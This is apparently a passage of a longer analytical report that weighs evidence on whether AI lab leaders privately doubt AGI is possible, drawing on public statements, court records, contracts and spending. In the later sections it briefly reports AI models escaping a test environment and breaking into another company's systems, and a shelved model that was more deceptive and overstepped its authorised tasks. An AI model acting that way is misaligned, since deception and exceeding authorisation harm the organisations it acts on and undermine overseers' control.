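Running a model may take more electricity than training it did. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much as generating 30 trillion. A copy that generates 50 tokens a second around the clock produces about 1.6 billion a year. About 19,000 copies would therefore use as much computation in a year as the training run, and a million copies would use about 50 times as much. The difference in electricity is probably larger, because chips usually leave more of their capacity unused when answering requests than when training.

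Running models already takes more power than training them. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35 percent of the power US AI servers drew in 2024 and that this share will fall to about 20 percent by 2030. Some of the capacity for running models sits unused. Smith and colleagues also assume that servers answering requests will run at about 20 percent of their capacity on average in 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest times. AI agents that work at night could use some of this spare capacity without new grid connections, though they would use more electricity.

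How many copies of an AGI the grid could support depends on how efficient each one is. Suppose a copy works at the speed of a person and draws one kilowatt, 50 times as much as a human brain. About 160 million people in the US work roughly 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 38 million copies running continuously could match their hours. They would draw 38 gigawatts, slightly less than the 41 gigawatts that Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to average in 2030. If each copy needed 10 kilowatts, they would draw 380 gigawatts, three-quarters of current average US generation, and the grid would limit their spread for decades.

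The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that agents and other new uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. An AGI that is expensive to run might therefore do only the most valuable work for years. It would still be an AGI by any definition based on what a system can do, but it might not meet the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system that uses too much power to do most jobs arguably doesn't outperform people at them.

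## What lab leaders say in public about AGI

The claim is that lab leaders (the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies with the most capable models) secretly think nobody can build AGI, but predict it in public because doing so brings in money. If they did think this, it would be some evidence that AGI is impossible, because they see unreleased models and failed experiments that outsiders don't.

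Lab leaders also express plenty of doubts openly. People often run these together, but a leader may doubt any of four things:

- that AGI is possible
- that it is near
- that current methods will reach it
- that "AGI" is a useful word

Only doubt that AGI is possible conflicts with trying to build it. An engineer in 1900 could have thought that "flying machine" was a vague term, that one was years away and that balloons were a dead end, and still have been right to work on aeroplanes. Doubts about timing and methods do matter to investors, though. A leader who promised AGI in two years while privately expecting it in twenty would be misleading them even if AGI is possible.

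### The argument that AGI talk is marketing

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told the news agency AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He thinks warnings about danger also serve that purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone else dependent on it.

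Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI also serve a political purpose. They attract public spending and help to hold off regulation, for example by building support for the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Other critics focus on the term itself. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, calls AGI a "meta marketing term". Glassner (2026), who mentally replaces the term with "bopperousness", says in *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)* that the popular press now uses it as "almost entirely a marketing phrase".

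Kersting is right about the investments, but they only give leaders a motive. Someone who needs an investment to pay off has a reason to predict AGI whether or not they believe in it, so the prediction hardly helps to tell believers from doubters. Suppose that 95 percent of sincere believers in charge of an AI company would predict AGI in public, and that 90 percent of secret doubters would do the same for the money. Someone who starts with even odds that a leader is sincere, and then hears the leader predict AGI, should raise the probability to

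0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

By the same reasoning, optimistic statements can't clear anyone of the charge. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are better evidence.

Some of the critics' own descriptions fit believers better than doubters. Hanna and Bender write about the mysticism around AGI and cite Ilya Sutskever, who led chants of "Feel the AGI!" when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Monroe writes of "true believers" who can't accept that the industry is running into limits.

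Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, gave AFP a simpler explanation for the gap in opinion between companies and universities. People who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them. If so, the leaders are sincere, but their confidence is poor evidence that they are right, because many of the doubters went to work elsewhere.

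### Altman's changing statements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said such different things about AGI that almost anyone can find a quotation that supports their view. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) includes "AGI achieved internally" among Altman's claims. It shouldn't be counted as one, because he posted it on Reddit in September 2023 and soon added that he was joking.

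In December 2024 Sam Altman predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less", as Heath reported for the Verge. The next month he wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Futurism observed that this suited a company asking for ever more money and computers. But that month he also called AGI "a very sloppy term", in an interview that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarises. When rumours spread that OpenAI had made a secret breakthrough, he denied that it had built AGI, according to Fortune (2025). The denial lost OpenAI some free publicity, so it is better evidence of what he thought than the blog post.

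Sam Altman's best-known sceptical remark about AGI dates from August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5. When CNBC asked whether the model brought AGI closer, he answered that AGI is "not a super useful term". According to Newsio (2025), which reposted the report, his reason was that rapid progress makes the concept harder to define. He had made a similar point at a conference in June, saying that whether people declare AGI in 2026 or 2028 matters much less than the steady rate of progress (AI Magazine, 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that he also said GPT-5 was not AGI because it couldn't keep learning.

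He kept predicting major advances in AI after the August remark, although the remark on its own sounds as if he was giving up on AGI. Soon afterwards he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that can do things people can't, Fortune reports. In October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is hardly less ambitious than AGI.

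In February 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that a few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Later that month he said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). By July he thought AGI was very close and GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese summary of a podcast interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

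OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, an AI-written blog post that cites the Guardian. But at a preview for customers, he said he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, and called that "a very AGI-like thing". He also told Axios (2026) that much more capable models were coming soon, and that progress on safety would determine the pace of releases.

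Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, telling reporters "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can use to its advantage with no downside.

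This episode is the best evidence for the marketing argument. OpenAI's president used the term "AGI" to launch a product within days of its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissing the term as marketing, and he used it so loosely that nobody could prove him wrong. But using the term loosely doesn't show that he secretly thinks nobody can build AGI. Nearly all of Altman's complaints have been about the term, and his forecasts have stayed optimistic.

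### The other leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, also reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs, naming gaps such as learning from a few examples and learning continuously. His standard for AGI is unusually high, since it requires every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

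In January he said AGI was five to ten years away, which meant 2031 to 2036. By October he expected it within two to three years, by 2029 at the latest, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His caution in January did not help Google compete with its rivals' promises, which makes it easier to believe that he means the later forecast.

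Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is more optimistic but uses an easier standard. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional estimate of 65 percent for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Kersting's explanation fits Legg badly, because Legg's forecast is much older than the investments. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he still expected human-level AGI around 2028. DeepMind was then a small start-up that had to please investors but didn't have to justify spending on today's scale.

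Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes some of the boldest forecasts. At Davos he predicted that in one year AI would be doing everything software developers do, and that in two it would be doing "Nobel-level" research in several fields. He also expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. Yet Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* lists him among those playing down AGI, because he has "always disliked" the term. According to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, a summary of an Atlantic article, he prefers "powerful AI" because he considers "AGI" overhyped. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has called the term "outdated".

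Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI, has the worst record among these forecasters. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. In March 2026 the leading models still did far worse than ordinary people on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A forecast this wrong could come from salesmanship or sincere overconfidence, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

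Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta was committed to "building full general intelligence", though he admitted he had no short definition of it. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was openly saying that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. LeCun left that November to found a company that trains world models on video, and says his opinion had made him unpopular at Meta. He expects his own approach to be "the next AI revolution", so his doubts are about language models rather than whether AI can reach human-level intelligence.

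Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, holds a milder version of this view. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that current approaches would go some distance and then "peter out". He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He doubts the methods OpenAI uses, but that doubt also suits a founder who is raising money for new research.

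Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to Altman in February 2026 by telling Forbes, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*. He had earlier dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". But Nadella also had a financial interest, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have restricted its access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, as Goldman reported in 2025. Discounting Altman's optimism because of money is therefore a reason to discount some of Nadella's scepticism too.

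Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the labs. In 2024 he said that AGI might be five years away if it meant passing any test people can pass, and after the release of Astra he said it had arrived. He profits from nearly every new AI data centre, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that AGI is close or already here.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, openly calls AGI unrealistic. He told the New York Times in April 2024 that AGI rhetoric was about creating God, and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in A.G.I." He gave no argument that a machine could never match people, and may have been rejecting only a godlike version of AGI.

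### What is left for "AGI is impossible"

Sorted by kind, the leaders' public doubts look like this:

| What they doubt | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| That AGI is possible | Mensch, arguably |
| That AGI is near | Nadella; Hassabis in January 2026; Sutskever, who allows up to 20 years |
| That current methods will reach it | LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis; Altman, mildly |
| That the word is useful | Altman, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |

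The table leaves out remarks that a particular model isn't AGI, because everyone still trying to build AGI can agree with them. It also leaves out people who don't run a leading lab, such as Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, who called AGI marketing "hypnosis". Altman belongs in the third row because of his remark about "medium-sized breakthroughs". A reader of Marcus's newsletter also quotes Altman as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Altman thought current models were now smart enough to help find it.

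That leaves one leader out of thirteen who may think AGI is impossible, and he doesn't hide his opinion. It hasn't kept investors away from his company, Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more, so belief in AGI may still help a company raise money, but a doubter can evidently run an AI company without pretending to believe. The table can't show whether any of the other leaders are pretending, because a leader who successfully hid such a doubt wouldn't be in the first row.

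### What the AAAI survey asked

Barfield contrasts the leaders' forecasts with a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to yield AGI. Barfield reasonably takes this as support for LeCun's view of language models.

The survey question was about a method, so a researcher who expected a new kind of network to become AGI by 2030 should have answered "unlikely". LeCun and Sutskever, who are both trying to build such a system, could have given the same answer. The result therefore doesn't show that most respondents think AGI is impossible. The respondents were also mostly academics, so the survey is weak evidence of what lab leaders believe.

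### Why the language softened in 2025

The change of tone in 2025 is probably the main reason people suspect that lab leaders have lost faith in AGI. Goldman reports two explanations. One is a retreat from hype. Talk of AGI had raised hopes that the technology couldn't meet, and GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a breakthrough. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, called the shift "very healthy", since markets reward results more than talk of superintelligence "someday".

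Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, offers the other explanation. He thinks Altman called the term useless to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. In his view, it is "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". He compares this to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

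Neither explanation implies that the leaders think AGI is impossible. If they were retreating from hype, they had promised too much too soon. If Tegmark is right, they believe in AGI more than they admit, which is the opposite of private doubt. Gizmodo suggests a third explanation, that language models can't become AGI and the industry was backing away from its promise, but that would be a doubt about the method, not about whether AGI is possible.

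Later events fit the retreat from hype better than Tegmark's explanation. Altman was again saying AGI was close by February 2026, and OpenAI's claims grew as its models improved. If OpenAI had been avoiding the word to keep regulators away, September 2026 was a bad time to bring it back. Six weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. But disappointment with GPT-5 isn't the whole explanation either, because Altman had called AGI a sloppy term seven months before that model came out.

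Tegmark's explanation is also in tension with Hanna and Bender's, because he thinks companies hold off regulation by keeping quiet about AGI, while they think companies do it by talking about AGI. Both could be true of different audiences, since a promise of AGI might win over a politician who wants economic growth and alarm one who worries about safety. But a critic who treats both talk and silence as signs of bad faith would reach the same conclusion whatever the leaders said.

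## What private records and conduct show about lab leaders' beliefs

A "doubter" here means someone who thinks nobody can build AGI, not someone who doubts the timing, the methods or the word. A doubter who led a lab would be careful in public, but might be more candid in a diary, in an email to a colleague or under oath. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, put much material of this kind on the record. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports reading thousands of pages of it. Leaders' conduct is also evidence, especially if it costs them money.

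### Weighing evidence about a hidden belief

Evidence supports hidden doubt only if a doubter is more likely to produce it than a believer. Suppose that 60 percent of doubters in charge of an AI company would put adverts in its chatbot, and that 40 percent of believers would. Adverts are then 1.5 times likelier under doubt. Someone who starts with a 20 percent chance that a leader is a doubter has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The adverts multiply those odds by 1.5:

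0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 27 percent

So evidence that clearly favours doubt may still leave belief much more likely. If the same leader then did something that a doubter would be half as likely to do as a believer, the chance that the leader is a doubter would fall to about 16 percent.

Readers can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose the company also launches a video app and sets a revenue target, and that each of these, like the earlier evidence, is 1.5 times as likely if its leaders doubt AGI. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 three times would raise the chance of doubt from 20 to 46 percent. But all three may have the same cause, a need for money to buy chips, which leaders who believe in AGI would have too. Anyone who already knows that the company needs money learns little more from the app and the target.

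### The founders' emails

OpenAI (2024) published many of its founders' early emails to defend itself against Musk, and others came out in court. They were private, but several are requests for money. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk was rich and already afraid of AI, so someone who doubted AGI but wanted his money might have written the same thing.

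Sutskever's July 2017 email, "The business of building AGI", is more informative. He thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm would offer "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", though finding that algorithm might take another two to four years. These forecasts were far too optimistic. By Nesov's estimate, a single leading training system now costs more than twice what Sutskever allowed for hardware.

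Sutskever was also asking for money to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But he listed several ideas that were still missing, such as how a system could use what it learns about one thing to learn another. He probably would have left those gaps out if he hadn't believed his own pitch.

Musk's emails are better evidence, because he was funding the people he wrote to and had little to gain by misleading them. In February 2016 he told Sutskever that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. Later that month he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

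The other founders lost their largest donor in a dispute over control in September 2017. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes an email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the company they were planning would let him end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

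Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to worry about who will control it, but might pretend to worry in order to gain control of a company, which is valuable anyway. According to Local News Matters, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed a structure in which Musk would hold a bare majority and each of them 11 percent, so they had money at stake as well as principles. Even so, people who believed AGI was possible seem considerably more likely to have written the email than people who doubted it.

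Two other passages in it give some support to the suspicion of private doubt. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic. They sound a little like people who have worked towards a goal for years without quite expecting to reach it. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" California Insider reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Altman with this question at the trial. But Molo was suggesting that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive, and Altman could have cared more about power than about AGI and still have been sure that AGI was possible.

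A January 2018 email from Brockman to Musk comes closest to supporting the critics' suspicion. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever were "able to convince reputable people that AGI can really happen" within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite" for investing. So OpenAI's founders knew that belief in AGI brought in money. But people who sincerely believe in AGI also try to convince investors, so the email is only weak evidence that the founders doubted it.

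### Brockman's notes to himself

Brockman's private notes from 2017, which he did not write to impress an audience, became the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, and the judge quoted them when she sent the case to trial. In one entry, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The passage was about getting away from Musk (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026.

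The entry strongly suggests that Brockman wanted to be rich, but it is only weak evidence that he doubted AGI, because someone who believed in AGI would also expect a share in the company that built it to be worth an enormous amount.

In another entry, Brockman does raise the question of hidden doubt, but about Musk. In November 2017, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told Brockman that he wouldn't risk his personal fortune on OpenAI because he wasn't going to give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why Musk wouldn't, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. This is a reasonable test of belief, but Musk may have had another reason to hold back. He wanted control in return for his money and had just failed to get it. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he even talked about his children controlling AGI, which would be odd if he thought nobody could build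 it. OpenAI was his opponent in court when it published this, but Altman testified similarly under oath, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports.

### Doubts inside Microsoft

The clearest private scepticism in the record comes from Microsoft, which was deciding whether to give OpenAI more cheap computing. In a 2017–18 email thread, Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, answered that he had visited about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes both emails.

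Shum doubted that AGI was near, not that it was possible, and he didn't run one of the labs at issue. OpenAI was then mostly teaching a program to play the video game Dota 2, and ChatGPT was almost five years away, so his judgement holds up well. His email also indicates that executives put such doubts in writing and that lawyers can get hold of what they write.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 anyway. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, according to GeekWire, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected most of the profit to come from selling cloud computing. So OpenAI could attract its most important investor for ordinary business reasons. Like Mistral's success with investors, this suggests leaders don't have to fake a belief in AGI to raise money.

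### What witnesses said about Altman

Several former colleagues accuse Altman of dishonesty. Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Fortune (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former board member who voted to dismiss Altman that November, described a pattern "related to his honesty and candor". If they are right, Altman's assurances about his own beliefs deserve less weight.

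But the same witnesses were well placed to notice if Altman was faking his belief in AGI. Sutskever spent about a year collecting 52 pages of evidence against him. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He was complaining that Altman made that goal harder to reach. In their reported testimony, neither he nor Toner accused Altman of believing it could not be reached.

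Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly so that no one person would control AGI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports. Their testimony is only slightly better evidence of their beliefs than an interview would be. Lying under oath is a crime, but prosecutors can rarely prove that someone lied about a belief, and both men needed the jury to think well of their motives.

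The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't show what lab leaders privately believe either. The jury sided with OpenAI in under two hours, after OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Leaked memos

Leaders also write to their own staff, who know the technology well and are harder to fool than the public. In a memo The Information obtained in November 2025, Altman warned employees of a difficult period because Google was catching up, but he still wanted most researchers to stay focused on superintelligence. In a message Wired obtained in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that staying at the frontier would be much harder without investment from the Gulf states, although he disliked the idea of enriching dictators.

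Both memos are weaker evidence than Brockman's diary. They are consistent with believing that AGI is possible, but a leader who doubted it would also need money and motivated researchers, and so might write the same things. The head of a large AI company also has to expect that any message to all staff will leak.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft treated AGI as an event with financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording:

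| Date | What the agreement provided |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft may commercialise OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits its earliest investors may receive, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technology |

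The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI, which The Information reported in December 2024, makes more sense as a repayment rule than as a confession that AGI means nothing more than profit. OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, and the threshold kept it from declaring AGI and cutting them off before it could pay them. The amounts fit this reading. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in January 2023 a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, so Microsoft's share would account for most of the $100 billion.

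The profit threshold doesn't work as a definition of AGI, because Apple earns about $100 billion a year without AGI, and a lab that gave AGI away would earn nothing from it. But lawyers often write definitions that a court can apply, even if they don't match what anyone means by the term. Someone who believed in AGI might also have agreed to a profit figure to avoid years of litigation over what counts as intelligence.

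The October 2025 revision made AGI matter less. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reads this agreement as the end of the clause.

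Giving up the clause could be a sign of doubt, since leaders who thought AGI unlikely would accept less for it. Suppose a declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI $100 billion. If its leaders put the chance of AGI during the contract at 1 percent, the clause was worth about $1 billion to them, and at 30 percent about $30 billion. But OpenAI gave up the clause as part of a larger deal, which also ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and capped OpenAI's payments, at $38 billion according to The Information. A cap is worth most to a company that expects its revenue to grow very quickly, as believers in AGI do. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell what price OpenAI put on the clause itself.

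Microsoft's motives are just as unclear. Goldman reported in 2025 that the company was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the talks. Microsoft may have expected AGI, or it may have feared that OpenAI would declare AGI for convenience.

### Writings from before there was money to raise

Statements that leaders made before they had a company to promote are better evidence of their beliefs than later ones. Legg's 2011 forecast is one example. Another is a February 2014 blog post by Altman, who had no AI company at the time. He wrote that AI "likely won't work", which he said is true of almost any new technology. But he thought AGI might work and, if it did, would be the biggest development in technology ever.

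That is real doubt, and he published it under his own name. It is also how an investor who backs long shots thinks, and it doesn't amount to believing AGI impossible. A year later he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A cynic could read that warning as an attempt to court Musk, whom he approached about an AI project three months later. That motive doesn't explain the 2014 post, because someone preparing to sell AGI would hardly begin by saying that AI would probably fail.

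### Spending and products

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, when its revenue that year was about $13 billion. It later planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing on Amazon's chips, while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Such commitments could bankrupt the company, so people who expect AI to stall would normally avoid them.

But OpenAI's leaders aren't risking $250 billion of their own money. If the company failed, its founders would lose their shares, and its investors and suppliers would bear most of the other losses. The spending could also pay off without AGI if enough people bought ordinary AI services. TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), which summarises a talk-show discussion, describes Oracle's Larry Ellison as philosophically sceptical of AGI even though his company is betting heavily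 on AI. If that is right, someone who doubts AGI can still spend on this scale. OpenAI's commitments are therefore good evidence that its leaders expect AI to be very valuable, but only weak evidence that they expect AGI.

A leader who doubted AGI might also sell shares before everyone else found out. Brockman evidently kept a very large stake. Altman told Musk in a 2022 message that he had never owned equity in OpenAI. He therefore lacked the simplest financial motive for hype, although he could still gain status, and his other investments could benefit.

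Advertising and consumer apps, by contrast, are evidence that lab leaders doubt AGI. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus". By 2022, according to Mira Murati's notes from the time, its most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told employees was necessary for Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI later introduced adverts and the video app Sora. Some observers take such moves as a sign of weaker belief in AGI, according to the TBPN discussion.

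The doubters have a point about timing, because building an advertising business would be a strange use of good engineers if AGI were a year away. But someone who expected AGI in five or ten years would have to pay for chips until then, and adverts are a proven way to raise the money. A ratio of 1.5 probably overstates how much this evidence favours the doubters.

### Safety decisions

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The delay cost OpenAI sales, so publicity alone is a poor explanation for the decision. But a leader who privately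 doubted AGI was possible would also have good reasons to hold the model back, because customers don't want software that deceives them, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that summer.

Anthropic also gave up revenue when it limited the full version of its Mythos model to trusted partners. Sherwood News reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Again, someone could worry about the model's existing hacking ability without believing in AGI.

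Spending on dangers that don't exist yet is more revealing, since only someone who expects much more powerful systems has a reason to prepare for them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received that much computing power. The broken promise is among the better evidence of private doubt, because a leader who expected superintelligence within the decade had a strong reason to keep it. But that leader also faced competitors and a shortage of computing power, and companies often neglect distant risks that their leaders sincerely believe in.

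### Why people left

If leaders told colleagues in private that AGI was a sham, some of those colleagues would probably leave and say so. Most people who left OpenAI have gone on to build AI elsewhere. Seven of its former leaders founded Anthropic, and Sutskever and Musk also started AI companies.

Others left because they thought OpenAI was careless with a powerful technology. Jan Leike, who led the superintelligence team with Sutskever, wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose them is strong evidence of his own beliefs, but only indirect evidence of what his bosses believed.

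Non-disparagement agreements are a reason not to read too much into former employees' silence. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested shares if they didn't sign one. But it then released most of them from these agreements, so they have been free to talk for more than two years.

### No witness to private disbelief

No named insider is known to have testified that a lab leader privately thinks AGI is impossible, and no leader says so in the disclosed emails, notes or memos.

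This absence means more if a doubter was likely to leave a trace. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for one, because a donor who regrets a gift generally has to prove that someone lied to him when he gave it, as Fortune explains. A founder's note saying that AGI was only a story for donors would have been ideal evidence. GeekWire says the exhibits it read were a partial record selected to support Musk's case, which makes it less likely that his side had such a note and left it out. But Musk runs an AI company, so his lawyers may not have wanted to encourage the idea that AGI is a sham. People also tend to discuss embarrassing things on the phone, and some doubters never tell anybody.

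Suppose that a secret doubter at the top of OpenAI had a 30 percent chance of leaving a trace that would have come out by now. Finding nothing is then 0.7 times as likely under doubt as under belief, and a starting estimate of 20 percent falls to

(0.25 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 15 percent

No comparable lawsuit has made public the private records of the leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. If a trace of private doubt at those labs has only a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 19.
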